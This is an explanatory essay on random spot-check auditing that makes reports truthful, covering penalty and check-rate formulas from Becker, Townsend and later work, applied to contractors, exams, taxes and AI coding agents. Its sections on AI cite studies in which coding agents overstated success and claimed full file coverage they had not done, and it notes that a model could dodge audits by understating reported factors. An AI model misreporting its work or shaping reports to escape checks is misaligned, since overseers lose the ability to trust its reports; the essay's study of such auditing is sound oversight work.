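# Checking a Random Sample of an Agent's Reports to Make Its Reporting Truthful

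## What checking a sample of reports is meant to achieve

Random auditing is a way to get honest reports from someone who could profit from false ones. The recipient checks a few randomly chosen reports against the facts and penalises any falsehood found. If the penalty is large enough given the chance of a check, a self-interested reporter does best by always telling the truth, even in the many reports that nobody checks. Economists worked out the basic theory in the 1960s and 1970s with criminals, borrowers and taxpayers in mind, and computer scientists now apply it to AI models that report on their own work.

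Suppose a company gives a contractor a backlog of 1,000 small software repairs, and the contractor files a short report on whether each one is done. To find out whether a report is true, an engineer has to open the code, rerun the tests and look at the result. If that takes an hour per report, checking them all would take about half a working year, so the company will check some of the reports and trust the rest. The company would face the same problem if the repairs were done by an AI coding agent (a language model that edits files and runs commands on its own and then writes up what it did).

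The company is the *principal*, the party that receives the reports, runs the checks and sets the payments, grades or training rewards. The contractor is the *agent*, the person, firm or AI model that makes the reports and may gain from false ones. A *check*, also called an audit, verification or spot check in the literature, compares one report with the *ground truth*, the fact that the report is about, as established by a source the principal trusts. Here the ground truth is the state of the code, which an engineer can inspect, but it is not always this easy to establish. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) collected 395 claims that coding agents had made about their work and then took back when a user challenged them. It could not classify 56 of these claims, even with the agents' admissions, because the records did not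 show the state of the work at the time.

The agent's *gain* is what it gets from an undetected false report, and its *loss* is what it forfeits when caught. Both are measured against what an honest report would have brought. If the company pays $50 for every repair reported as done and nothing for the others, an undetected false "done" gains the contractor $50. If the company only withholds the $50 when it catches a lie, the loss is zero, because an honest "not done" would have earned nothing either. The contractor then has a reason to lie about every unfinished repair unless the company checks them all. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) uses the same two quantities for a language-model agent that proposes actions to an overseer. The agent gains if a rule-breaking proposal gets through and loses if an audit detects the inconsistency.

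Under a *truthful scheme*, no agent can expect to do better by lying than by reporting honestly, though lying may do equally well. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne, 2026) distinguishes weak truthfulness, where honesty is one of the agent's best choices, from strict truthfulness, where it is the only one. A principal who can afford to spend a little more should prefer strict truthfulness. Under a *near-truthful scheme*, the agent's best choice may still include some false reports, but only a small share of reports are false or the exaggerations are small, within a bound that the principal knows. If securing honesty in the last few cases would cost the company more than the lies would, a near-truthful scheme is the better choice.

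### Where the problem arises

Tax auditing is a familiar example. In fiscal year 2025, the US tax agency, the IRS, closed 497,621 examinations, according to its *Compliance presence* page, and processed 271.4 million returns and other forms, according to its *SOI Tax Stats*. The two counts cover different things, so their ratio is not an audit rate, but the agency clearly accepts most of what it receives without an examination.

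Welfare offices and lenders face a similar choice. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) uses the example of Supplemental Security Income, a US programme that pays monthly cash only to applicants who, among other requirements, declare less than $2,000 in countable assets. Verifying every declaration is costly, so the agency can audit only a fraction of applicants. A foundation that pays grants based on recipients' own progress reports faces much the same problem.

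*Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat, 2026) bases its theory on a simple case from education. Students take an exam at home, where they can cheat freely, and report their own scores. The teacher can call a limited number of them into class to retake it. She wants each student's grade to match their real competence, with as few retakes as possible.

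AI agents are the newest case, and researchers have begun to measure how often their reports are wrong or misleading. Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of 435 work reports drawn from real conversations between developers and coding agents. In their separate collection of claims that agents had taken back, overstated success was by far the most common fault. In a more controlled test, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026, *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*) asked twelve models to review sets of files in five scenarios, then compared each final report with the log of what the agent had opened. In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. Of the reports on those incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading because the agent either claimed full coverage or did not mention the gap.

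Nobody had pressured these agents or instructed them to deceive, and Smyth and colleagues draw no conclusion about intent. Their figures show that a principal cannot take such reports at face value. Whether a penalty would change the reports depends on how it reaches the model.

### Estimating and deterring

The company can check a random sample of the 1,000 reports to estimate how many are false, or to deter the contractor from writing false ones. If 3 of 60 randomly chosen reports are false, the company can estimate that about 50 of the 1,000 are. To deter false reports, the company tells the contractor before the work starts that it will check some reports at random, and what the penalty for a false one will be. The contractor then bears this in mind when writing all 1,000.

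Estimating the share of false reports takes many checks. If 5% of the reports are false, 20 random checks will find none of them more than a third of the time. Estimating the share to within two percentage points, at 95% confidence, takes roughly 300 checks. Even then, about 35 false reports remain among the 700 unchecked ones, and the company does not know which they are.

National tax agencies do this on a large scale. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, describes how the IRS audits a random sample of returns to estimate part of the US tax gap (the tax that people owe but do not pay on time). An earlier round drew about 46,000 returns between 2001 and 2004, according to Accounting Today's *National Research Program Provides Tax Gap Measure*, with extra high-income returns so that researchers could draw reliable conclusions about subgroups. The IRS can learn about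 the whole population of returns from a sample of that size, but auditing the sample does not by itself correct the returns outside it.

Deterrence depends on what the agent expects. Before filing a false report, the contractor weighs the gain from getting away with it against the chance of a check and the loss that would follow. The company can therefore make fewer checks if it increases the loss. This doesn't work for estimation, because tripling the fine gives the company no more information about how many reports are false.

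Meir and colleagues give an extreme version, which they call Huge-Penalty. Grades run from 0 to 1. The teacher verifies each student with probability ε, and anyone whose verified score differs from the reported one receives a grade of −2/ε. The expected penalty for lying is ε times 2/ε, or 2, however small ε is, and no lie can gain a student more than 1. If one student in a thousand retook the exam, a student caught lying would get a grade of −2,000. No school could use this scheme, so they spend most of their paper on schemes with a minimum grade. When a caught student can lose only the grade, their scheme for grading everyone exactly right requires verifying everyone. Deterrence can therefore need far fewer checks than estimation, and how many fewer depends on how large a loss the principal can impose.

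If a small deterrent sample works, its 20 checks find nothing. But 20 checks will also often find nothing when 5% of reports are false, so a clean result is weak evidence that the contractor has become honest. A principal who wants both honest reporting and strong evidence of it has to check the larger sample at least some of the time.

### Becker and Townsend

The reasoning about chance and penalty goes back to the economist Gary Becker. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, reprinted from a 1968 essay) treats an offence as a choice like any other. A person commits it if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. If p is the probability of conviction, f the punishment in money terms and Y the income from the offence, the offender's expected utility is p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y), where U is how much a given income is worth to that person. Raising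 either p or f lowers this expected utility and so reduces offences. Becker used "crime" broadly, to include tax evasion and traffic violations.

He then asks whether a government should raise the probability of conviction, p, or the punishment, f. Catching and convicting people costs money for police, judges and juries. If offenders are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about the average outcome, then halving p and doubling f saves money on enforcement without changing deterrence. Taken to its limit, the argument implies that the probability of conviction should be arbitrarily close to zero and the punishment correspondingly high. The argument is even stronger if offenders dislike risk.

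Becker did not think that actual offenders fit this description. The studies he cites, covering seven felonies in the United States, found that the probability of conviction usually had more effect than the severity of punishment. On his theory, this means that offenders are on balance drawn to risk, and a rare, severe penalty deters such people less than a frequent, milder one with the same average. The principal in a reporting scheme should consider this before checking fewer reports and threatening a larger penalty instead. Becker also aimed to minimise the total loss to society, including the cost of enforcement, which generally means leaving some offences undeterred. By the same reasoning, it can be reasonable to accept a scheme that makes reporting nearly truthful.

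Robert Townsend applied the idea to reports in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979). In his model, one party, such as a firm with an investment project, privately learns the project's return. The other party can learn it too, without error, but only if someone pays for an audit. Townsend first considers contracts that fix in advance which announcements lead to an audit. The best of these resembles ordinary debt. The firm pays a fixed sum without being audited, unless it announces a return below some threshold, in which case an audit always follows, as bankruptcy would under a debt contract.

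He then allows audits to be random, and auditing every claim of a bad result turns out to be wasteful. Suppose a project returns either 100 or 40, and the firm owes 60 after a good result but only 30 after a bad one. After a good result, an honest firm keeps 40. A firm that lies keeps 70 if it isn't audited and, we assume, nothing if it is. Auditing 43% of claims of a bad result brings the liar's average just under 40. A firm that cares only about its average payoff will therefore report honestly, and the parties avoid more than half the audits. A firm that dislikes risk can be kept honest with even fewer.

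Townsend proves the general point for a case with two outcomes. He adds that if the penalty for being caught can be made severe enough, the probability of an audit can be arbitrarily close to zero, but not zero, because then nothing would discourage cheating. He considers the result a serious criticism of his own fixed contracts, and notes that bank inspections and IRS audits were already partly random.

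Zumer and colleagues summarise later work that kept the costly check but changed other parts of the model. In Border and Sobel (1987), the principal chooses payments and audit probabilities together. Ben-Porath and colleagues (2014) removed money from the allocation problem, and Estornell and colleagues (2021) gave the principal a fixed audit budget.

### What the simple theory assumes

The simple theory rests on four assumptions. Later sections relax each of them.

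Random checking assumes that the agent responds to expected reward. Becker noted that this does not require perfect knowledge or lightning calculation. But Meir and colleagues point out that agents may misreport even under a truthful scheme because they make honest mistakes, do not see why lying would not benefit them, or cannot verify that the principal follows the announced rule. They therefore require that a truthful student never receive less than her real competence, whatever the other students do.

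In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) apply Becker's calculation to language models. They say that a model has an incentive toward a behaviour only in the sense that the training signal makes that behaviour more probable. The model need not reason about rewards. On this reading, a penalty works by updating the model's weights. A threat written into a prompt is a different intervention, and researchers would have to test its effect separately.

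The agent must also be unable to predict which reports the principal will check, or to influence the selection by what it writes. If the engineer always opens the first five reports on a Monday, the contractor only has to be accurate in those five. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) considers models that report how much each factor influenced an answer. If an auditor looks only at the factors a model reports as important, the model can avoid scrutiny by understating a factor's influence. It can't avoid scrutiny this way if the chance of a check doesn't depend on what it reports.

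In the simple theory, checks always expose a false report and never condemn a true one. Townsend's audits work this way, but real audits often do not. For example, a competent student can have a bad day at the retake. Yang and colleagues built an automated detector for false claims in coding agents' reports, and it reached 93.06% on macro-F1, a score that averages performance over faithful and unfaithful reports. That is good for a machine reading logs, but it still makes errors, and when the penalty is heavy, even a few false alarms seriously harm honest agents.

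Finally, the agent has to believe that the penalty will follow, but the scheme undermines its own enforcement. *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria* (2026) models a government that promises to check reports at a rate independent of their content and to fine false ones. The promise has to be an enforceable commitment, because a regulator who expects every report to be true has no reason to pay for a check once the reports are in. The company with 1,000 repair reports has the same problem. If it trusts the scheme, the twenty hours of engineering time will seem like a waste to the company, and a contractor who realizes this has grounds to doubt that anyone will spend them.

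## Calculating how many checks make lying unprofitable

The contractor has not finished a repair and is deciding whether to report it as done. The company will check the report with probability p. An unchecked lie brings the gain, G, and a checked one costs the loss, L. Both are measured against honesty, which therefore scores zero, so a lie is worth on average

(1 − p) × G − p × L.

Honesty is the best choice, or ties for best, when this average is zero or less, which means that (1 − p)G is at most pL. Solving for p gives the lowest check probability that works:

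p ≥ G/(G + L).

Suppose an undetected false "done" gains the contractor $50, and one that the company finds leaves it $100 worse off than honesty would have. Then p has to be at least 50/150, or one report in three. A loss of $450 would bring it down to one in ten. Only the ratio of L to G matters, so doubling both changes nothing. (Here and below, worked figures without a named source are original arithmetic from the stated assumptions.)

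L is easy to get wrong because the contractor's net loss can differ from the fine. If the contractor keeps the $50 it received for the false "done" and pays a $100 fine, it ends up only $50 worse off than an honest contractor. The required check probability is then one half, not the one third that results from setting L to $100.

Das and colleagues set up their model in this second way. The agent always collects the payment for whatever it reported, and pays a penalty if an audit shows the report to be false. Lying stops being profitable when the probability of an audit equals the extra pay from lying divided by the penalty. This agrees with the formula above because their penalty must cancel the gain G and also impose the loss L, so it equals G + L. In one of their examples, a low claim pays 1, a high claim pays 2, and a false high claim carries a penalty of 4. A lie gains 1, so the principal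 has to audit one high claim in four.

The paper also cites two real penalty schedules. China's export-control authority fines unlicensed exporters between five and ten times their illicit turnover. If the whole turnover counts as gain (an overstatement, since the goods cost something), the authority would need to catch one shipment in five at the lowest fine and one in ten at the highest. Virginia charges a driver who evades a toll the unpaid toll plus a fee of up to $100. For a $5 toll and the full fee, the gain G is $5 and the loss L is $100, so catching just under 5% of evaders is enough. With a $25 fee, the state would need to catch about 17%.

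A cap on punishment limits L. In the home-exam problem that Meir and colleagues study, suppose that a student would get a grade of 0.5 by reporting honestly, and that the lowest grade a caught student can get is zero. A student who claims 0.9 stands to gain 0.4 and risks losing 0.5, so the teacher has to verify that claim 44% of the time.

### Ties, margins and missed lies

At exactly p = G/(G + L), the agent does equally well by lying or telling the truth. Das and colleagues assume that indifferent agents do whatever is worst for the principal, so their example has no optimal audit rate. Everyone with a low claim may lie at the threshold rate of one in four, and although they are honest at any higher rate, the principal could always save a little by choosing a slightly lower rate that is still above one in four.

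The practical answer is to fix a safety margin in advance. *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria* requires the truth to beat a lie by at least some amount δ on average, which changes the condition to

p ≥ (G + δ)/(G + L).

With a gain of $50, a loss of $100 and a margin of $10, the company checks 40% of reports instead of 33%. The paper uses the margin to guard against gains that the regulator has failed to model, and proves that lying stays unprofitable if the true gain exceeds the estimate by less than δ. The margin actually covers a slightly larger error than δ, since at a 40% check rate lying breaks even only when the contractor's gain reaches $66.67. A principal can also use the largest gain that seems plausible as G in the original formula, which is probably easier than choosing δ directly.

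Checks can also miss. If a check exposes a false report with probability d, the chance of catching a lie is p × d, and the requirement becomes

p ≥ G/(d(G + L)).

An engineer who spots 80% of false "done" reports would have to check 42% of all "done" reports rather than 33%, or 50% with the $10 margin. If d is below G/(G + L), here one third, lying stays profitable even when every report is checked, and the company needs better checks or a larger loss. Checks can also mistake honest errors for lies, and this happens more often as p rises.

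*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* combines p and d into a single detection probability and also accounts for the effort of writing the report. If a convincing lie takes more work than an honest report, less checking should be enough. The paper's inequality adds the effort of the misleading report and subtracts that of the honest one, but its expressions for expected utility show that the signs should be reversed. The error matters little when both reports are a few words long, but it would matter for an agent that has to fabricate test logs.

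In the paper's experiment, one GPT-4.1 agent proposes trades and another, the risk manager, audits 30% of them, so the detection probability cannot exceed 30%. In the baseline, the trader gains 1 if a bad proposal is accepted and loses 2 if it is detected, so deterrence needs a detection probability of one third. In a "temptation" setting, the gain is 2 and the loss is 1, so deterrence needs a probability of two thirds. A lie in that setting would be worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1 on average, ignoring writing costs. Only 0.4% of accepted proposals there broke the rules, compared with 0.2% in the baseline, even though a trader maximising its payoff should have lied whenever it could.

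The paper interprets this as deterrence holding up under adversarial incentives. But audits at that rate could not have deterred a payoff-maximising trader, which suggests another explanation. In the baseline setting, bad approvals also stayed below 1% when the risk manager audited nothing. The risk manager rejected ambiguous proposals that lacked checkable claims, which would have stopped some bad trades without audits, and the model may not have pursued its payoff very hard. The experiment therefore does not test the inequality. A proper test would vary the audit rate from below the predicted threshold to above it and measure whether the number of false reports changes there.

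### From one report to a batch

The company draws m of the n reports at random to check and does not say which. Each report is then checked with probability m/n, so the formula requires m ≥ nG/(G + L) to make a single lie unprofitable. But the contractor can lie more than once, so the scheme is of little use unless it also makes many lies together unprofitable.

Whether several lies can be profitable when one isn't depends on what the company does when it finds a lie. If it penalises each false report separately, k lies are worth k times as much as one lie, so if one is unprofitable, several are too.

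Suppose instead that finding any lie triggers a single loss L and cancels all the false gains in the batch. A contractor who tells k lies then gains k × G if every lie escapes and loses L otherwise. The first lie escapes with probability 1 − m/n. If it does, all m checks fall among the other n − 1 reports, so the second lie is slightly less likely to escape, and so on. The chance that all k escape is therefore at most (1 − m/n)^k.

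Write p for m/n. Then:

- The contractor's average return from k lies is at most (1 − p)^k × (kG + L) − L.
- One lie doesn't pay, which is the same as saying that 1/(1 − p) is at least 1 + G/L.
- Raising both sides to the power k, 1/(1 − p)^k is at least (1 + G/L)^k.
- By Bernoulli's inequality, (1 + G/L)^k is at least 1 + kG/L.
- So (1 − p)^k × (kG + L) is at most L, and the average return is zero or less.

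Each additional lie adds the same amount to the agent's possible gain but reduces the chance of keeping that gain by a constant factor, so the company only has to make the first lie unprofitable.

The argument fails if the company charges one fixed fine per batch and lets the contractor keep the gains from undetected lies, because the contractor can then profit by lying in bulk. Suppose the company checks 20 of 1,000 reports, each lie gains the contractor $2, and the fine is $100. A single lie loses money on average. But a contractor who lies in all 1,000 reports gives back the $2 gain on each of the 20 checked, pays the $100 fine, and comes out $1,860 ahead.

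### 667 checks or 2

Suppose the contractor earns $1 for each of the 1,000 reports, plus $2 for each undetected lie. If the company withholds pay only for the reports in which it finds a lie, L is $1, so p must be at least two thirds and the company must make 667 checks. If one proven lie costs the contractor its pay for the whole batch, L is $1,000, so p must be at least 2/1,002 and 2 checks are enough.

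| What one proven lie costs the contractor | L | Checks needed out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for that report | $1 | 667 |
| Pay for 10 reports | $10 | 167 |
| Pay for 100 reports | $100 | 20 |
| Pay for the whole batch | $1,000 | 2 |

(In the last three rows, the contractor also loses all its false gains from the batch.)

If each check takes an hour, the first scheme takes about four months of an engineer's time and the last takes a morning. The two schemes have the same reports, pay and temptation to lie, and differ only in how much honest pay the agent stands to lose if a lie is proven.

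When a lie puts the pay for the whole batch at risk, the number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the batch. The potential loss grows with the number of reports, so 2 checks are enough for a batch of 100, 1,000 or a million. The number needed is close to the gain from a lie divided by the honest pay per report. If a lie puts only its own report's pay at risk, the company has to check a fixed percentage of the reports instead, which means 67, 667 or 666,667 checks for the same batches.

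Two checks is still a bad choice in practice, because a single lie then loses the contractor only 0.4 cents on average. If the company has miscalculated, the contractor may profit most by lying in many reports. With one check instead of two, the contractor's best plan is to lie in 250 reports, for an average profit of $125. If the company makes both checks but the gain per lie is really $3, the best plan is about 111 lies. The report-by-report scheme fails even more abruptly. With 660 checks instead of 667, each lie earns 2 cents on average, and getting caught in one doesn't reduce the profit from the others, so a contractor who cares only about average profit will lie in all 1,000 reports.

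Raising the number of checks from 2 to 20 takes 18 more hours and deters lies that gain the agent up to about $20 each, ten times the company's estimate. Under a batch-wide penalty, that margin takes little extra work, and a principal seems to have little reason to go without it.

### When a caught agent loses only its false gains

Withholding $1,000 over one false report is often impossible because punishments are capped, or unjust because the report may be an honest mistake. Under a much milder rule, the contractor keeps its honest pay but loses all its false gains as soon as the company finds one lie. In the example, the company would then pay only the flat $1 per report.

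L is now zero, so the formula for one report requires checking everything. Nothing less will stop the first lie, because the contractor loses nothing if the company finds it. But the contractor will not lie in every report, because each further lie puts the gains from the earlier ones at risk.

Let x be the share of reports that are false. One random check misses the lies with probability 1 − x, and m checks all miss with probability of about (1 − x)^m. The contractor's average gain is therefore proportional to x × (1 − x)^m. Increasing x raises the first factor and lowers the second. The two effects balance when 1 − x equals m × x, which gives

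x = 1/(m + 1).

With 20 checks, the contractor profits most by falsifying 1/21 of its reports, or a little under 5%, whether the batch holds a thousand reports or a million. In a batch of 1,000, the exact optimum is 47 false reports, and the contractor escapes detection about 38% of the time. Its average profit is about $36, compared with the $2,000 it could make if the company checked nothing.

| Checks, m | Best share of false reports | Chance that no check finds one |
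|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 20% | 41% |
| 9 | 10% | 39% |
| 20 | 4.8% | 38% |
| 99 | 1% | 37% |

This scheme is nearly truthful and good enough for many purposes, and the company never takes away pay that was honestly earned. But the bound of 1/(m + 1) limits only the share of reports that are false. With 20 checks, a million reports could still contain about 48,000 false ones. A company that can tolerate 5% errors in a maintenance backlog may not be able to tolerate them in safety inspections, and lowering the bound to 1% takes 99 checks.

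The escape rate barely changes as the company adds checks, because the contractor responds by lying less, which keeps its risk of being caught roughly constant. The company should therefore expect to find a false report in about six batches out of ten, even when the scheme is working.

Adding even a modest loss of honest pay helps a great deal. If a proven lie also costs L, the best share of false reports becomes approximately

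x = (1 − mL/(nG))/(m + 1),

or zero if that is negative. With 20 checks on 1,000 reports and a $2 gain, an extra loss of $50 halves the lies, to about 2.4%. A loss of about $100 removes them, which matches the row for 100 reports' pay in the earlier table. A principal who cannot reach the fully truthful scheme therefore still gets something for each dollar of penalty it can impose.

### Attitudes to risk and misjudged gains

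All of this assumes that the agent is risk-neutral. The batch example shows how much Becker's point about attitudes to risk can matter. Let W be what the contractor earns by honesty and U(W) how much that income is worth to it. The condition for one lie becomes

p ≥ [U(W + G) − U(W)]/[U(W + G) − U(W − L)].

Under the whole-batch penalty, with W and L both $1,000 and G at $2, it takes 2 checks to deter a risk-neutral contractor from lying. It takes 1 check if the contractor dislikes risk and values income in proportion to its square root, and 4 if the contractor enjoys risk and values income in proportion to its square. When only one report's pay is at stake, deterring a single lie takes 667 checks for all three contractors, because attitudes to risk matter little over a dollar or two.

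The schemes with the fewest checks therefore depend most on a guess about the agent's attitude to risk. If people who file false reports are drawn to risk, as Becker's felony offenders seemed to be, a principal who assumes risk neutrality will check too little. When the calculation calls for only 2 checks, the principal can guard against this by doubling them, which takes two more hours.

The gain from lying is harder to estimate than the loss, because the principal sets the penalty but much of the gain may lie outside the contract. A false "done" might also win the contractor next year's work, or spare it an awkward conversation with a client. Gains also vary from report to report, and the number of checks has to be based on the largest, because the agent can choose where to lie. If the contractor would gain $50 by misreporting one repair in the batch and $2 by misreporting any of the others,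 the whole-batch scheme needs 48 checks rather than 2. A company that can identify the $50 repair beforehand would do better to check it every time and sample the others at random.

Raising L can also make a finding less likely. Becker notes that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very severe. An engineer who knows that a finding will cost a contractor a year's income might likewise pass a doubtful repair. In the first example, with a gain of $50, doubling the loss from $100 to $200 should cut the required check rate from 33% to 20%. But if the heavier penalty also means that only 60% of the false reports checked lead to a finding, the required rate returns to 33%.

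## Setting the penalty when punishment is capped

Das and colleagues prove that in their model a larger penalty never hurts the principal or lowers social welfare. The reasons to limit penalties come from outside the model. Border and Sobel (1987), in *Samurai Accountant*, point out that people cannot pay more than they own and that the law limits what a principal may do to them. Honest mistakes are another reason, because a contractor who wrongly believes that a repair is finished files the same false report as a liar and would face the same heavy penalty.

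Under *limited liability*, the principal can withhold a caught agent's reward but cannot make it pay anything more. The loss L is then whatever the agent would have earned by reporting honestly, which is a problem when that amount is small. In the first example, where a "done" earned $50 and a "not done" earned nothing, the principal had to check every "done" report.

The company can avoid this by paying for honest "not done" reports. If a "not done" earns $20, a false "done" earns the contractor $30 more if it isn't checked and loses it the $20 if it is, so checking 60% of the "done" reports is enough. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 repairs are finished. The company then pays $2,000 for the 100 "not done" reports and makes 540 checks instead of 900, which saves 360 hours of engineering time for less than $6 an hour. But finishing a repair now earns the contractor only $30 more than leaving it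 undone, so it may finish fewer.

### The home exam

Meir and colleagues work out the best version of this idea for their home exam. Each student's competence is a number between 0 and 1. In the basic model a retake in class reveals it exactly (they have other schemes for noisy retakes). A scheme is valid if it meets three hard requirements:

1. Telling the truth is at least as good for a student as any lie, whatever the other students do.
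2. A truthful student never gets a grade below her competence, even if others lie.
3. No grade is lower than −x, where x is the largest fine that the teacher can impose. Limited liability means that x is zero.

The second requirement protects a truthful student from other people's errors but not from her own. If she honestly overestimates her score and the teacher calls her in, she gets the same grade as a cheat. So x should be something the teacher is willing to impose on such a student.

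The scheme itself is short. The teacher picks a cutoff, c, and announces that:

- a student who reports c or less gets a grade of c, without a check;
- a student who reports a higher score, t, faces a check with probability (t − c)/(t + x). She gets −x if the check shows that the report is false, and t otherwise.

To see why this works, take a student who falsely reports some t above c, and write q for the probability of a check. Her expected grade is

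(1 − q) × t − q × x = t − q × (t + x) = t − (t − c) = c.

A false report at or below the cutoff also brings c, so every lie brings c, whatever the student claims and however competent she is. A truthful report brings a student c if her competence is at or below the cutoff, and her own competence if it is above, so nobody gains by lying.

The check probability is G/(G + L), where G is what a student gains from a successful lie and L is what she loses from a failed one. A student at or below the cutoff c receives c if she reports honestly. If she falsely claims t, she gains t − c if the lie succeeds and loses c plus the fine x if it fails, so the check probability is (t − c)/(t + x). With a cutoff of 0.5 and no fine, the teacher checks 17% of students who claim 0.6 and half of those who claim a perfect score. A fine of 1 lowers the rate for a claim of 0.9 from 44% to 21%. Raising the cutoff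 also reduces checking, because students at or below it then have less to gain from a lie and more to lose.

Students above the cutoff do strictly better by being honest. For example, a student with a competence of 0.8 would lose 0.3 on average by lying. But students at or below the cutoff do equally well with any report, so the teacher again needs a safety margin. If she checks with probability (t − c + 0.05)/(t + x), any lie above the cutoff is worth 0.05 less than the truth. Reports below the cutoff still all earn the same grade, so students have no reason to be accurate there, and the teacher should read such a report only as "no more than c".

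### Why no valid scheme does better

For any valid scheme, Meir and colleagues show, there is a cutoff scheme with no more bias and no more checks, whatever the distribution of scores. (Bias is the amount by which a truthful student's expected grade exceeds her competence.)

The proof starts from any valid scheme and changes the grade for every detected lie to −x. This makes lying less attractive and doesn't change truthful students' grades, so the scheme is still valid. Let c be the expected grade from the best available lie. All detected liars get the same grade, so the value of a lie does not depend on who tells it.

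The first requirement then implies that every honest student must expect at least c, since otherwise she would tell that lie. A student whose competence is below c therefore gets at least the difference as extra. The cutoff scheme gives her exactly that difference and gives no one else anything extra, so its bias is as low as possible.

The second requirement determines how many checks are needed. A student who reports t and is not checked must get at least t, because she may be telling the truth. Falsely reporting t is therefore worth at least (1 − q)t − qx. This cannot exceed c, the value of the best lie, so q must be at least (t − c)/(t + x), the rate in the cutoff scheme.

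To remove all bias, the teacher must set the cutoff c no higher than the lowest competence in the class. If some students have a competence of zero, c must also be zero, and under limited liability the probability of checking a claim of t becomes t/t, or 1. Exact grading without fines therefore requires the teacher to check every student who reports more than zero. A student who knows nothing loses nothing when caught, so only certain detection will stop her from claiming more. If the teacher knows that everyone in the class can score at least 0.3, she can set the cutoff there without any bias, and a claim of 0.9 then needs a check with probability only 2/3.

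### Choosing between bias, checks and fines

Suppose competence is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the teacher sets the cutoff at 0.5. Half the students then get a grade of 0.5, which is on average 0.25 more than they deserve, so the bias across the whole class is 0.125. The teacher has to check 15.3% of the class if she cannot impose a fine, and 6.8% if she can fine a cheat 1. The same calculation for other cutoffs and fines gives:

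| Cutoff, c | Average bias | Students checked, x = 0 | Students checked, x = 1 | Students checked, x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 30.7% | 10.7% |
| 0.25 | 0.031 | 40.3% | 16.2% | 5.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 15.3% | 6.8% | 2.6% |
| 0.75 | 0.281 | 3.4% | 1.6% | 0.6% |

Without fines, the first bit of bias saves by far the most work. Moving the cutoff from 0 to 0.25 adds 0.031 to the average grade and spares 60% of the class a retake, whereas moving it from 0.5 to 0.75 adds 0.156 and spares only another 12%. Fines are most useful to a teacher who insists on unbiased grades. With a fine equal to one full grade, she can get them by checking fewer than a third of her students. The safety margin of 0.05 adds relatively few checks. With a cutoff of 0.5 and no fine, it raises the share of students checked from 15.3% to 18.8%.

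But the average bias can be small even when the weakest students' grades are far too high. With a cutoff of 0.5, a student who knows nothing gets the same grade as one who knows half the material. If 0.5 is also the pass mark, everyone passes. A teacher with a pass mark should keep the cutoff below it, even if a higher cutoff would give an acceptable average bias.

Real scores are usually less spread out than in this example, which reduces the bias for a given number of checks. Using the 2022 distribution of scores on the SAT, a standardised test for US college admissions, Meir and colleagues calculate that a teacher who cannot impose fines could keep the expected bias below 5% of the grade by checking 20% of students. With evenly spread scores, the same number of checks would leave a bias of almost 10%. These calculations use published distributions, so they don't show whether real students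 would understand the scheme and respond to it.

The other example is income tax, where the "grade" is the share of income that a taxpayer keeps. In the 2013 US data, nobody has a grade near zero. A cutoff of 0.6 therefore produces no bias, and the tax authority audits 30% of taxpayers. Raising the cutoff to 0.75, which caps everyone's tax rate at 25%, cuts audits to 14.6% and creates an average bias of only 0.003.

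Under that second scheme, the lost revenue would be more than 0.3% of total income, because the 0.3% average weights all taxpayers equally and the whole gift goes to people in the top brackets. The example also shows that penalties can be harsh even under limited liability, since a caught cheat loses all of their income, though nothing beyond it. A tax authority that could take only part of a cheat's income would have to audit more people or accept more bias.

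The teacher does not need to know the distribution of competence for the scheme to be truthful, since that holds for any cutoff. She does need it to choose the cutoff that gives her the bias she wants. She could estimate it from the students' reports, but a student might then lie in order to shift her own cutoff. Meir and colleagues solve this by setting each student's cutoff from the reports of all the others. If the teacher aims for an average bias of β in a class of n students, the scheme keeps it to at most β + 1/n and requires no more checks than if she had known the distribution. The extra 1/n could be as much as 0.05 in a class of 20, which is a lot for a grade between 0 and 1, but only 0.001 among 1,000 students. (A teacher who knew exactly how many students there were at each level could use a different scheme that does better still.)

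### Rewarding agents who turn out to be honest

The proof that the cutoff scheme is optimal depends on the second requirement, that an honest agent receives everything she has earned even when her report isn't checked. A principal who drops this requirement can check less by holding back part of what the agent has earned and paying it only when a check confirms her report.

Border and Sobel found this in a model of a principal, such as a tax collector, who wants money from an agent whose wealth he does not know. The principal sets a payment for each level of wealth the agent might report, a probability of an audit, and a second payment that replaces the first if there is an audit. The agent can never pay more than he owns, and the principal can never pay out more than he took.

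In their numerical example, half of the agents own 1, a quarter own 2 and a quarter own 3, and each audit costs the principal 1. The scheme that raises the most money, net of audit costs, is:

| Reported wealth | Payment without an audit | Chance of an audit | Payment after an audit confirms the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60% | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 20% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 0% | – |

An agent caught lying loses everything. An agent who owns 2 and reports it truthfully hands over all of it and has a one in five chance of getting it all back, so he keeps 0.4 on average. If he claims to own only 1, he keeps 1 the 40% of the time he isn't audited, so he again averages 0.4. An agent who owns 3 averages 0.8 whatever he reports.

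The refund reduces the number of audits the principal needs, because the principal can take more in advance from every agent and give refunds only to the honest ones. Suppose instead that an agent who reports 2 paid 1.6 whether or not he was audited, which is the same on average for an honest agent. An agent who owns 3 could then report 2 and keep 1.4 if he wasn't audited, instead of 1. To deter him, the principal would have to audit 43% of reports of 2 rather than 20%.

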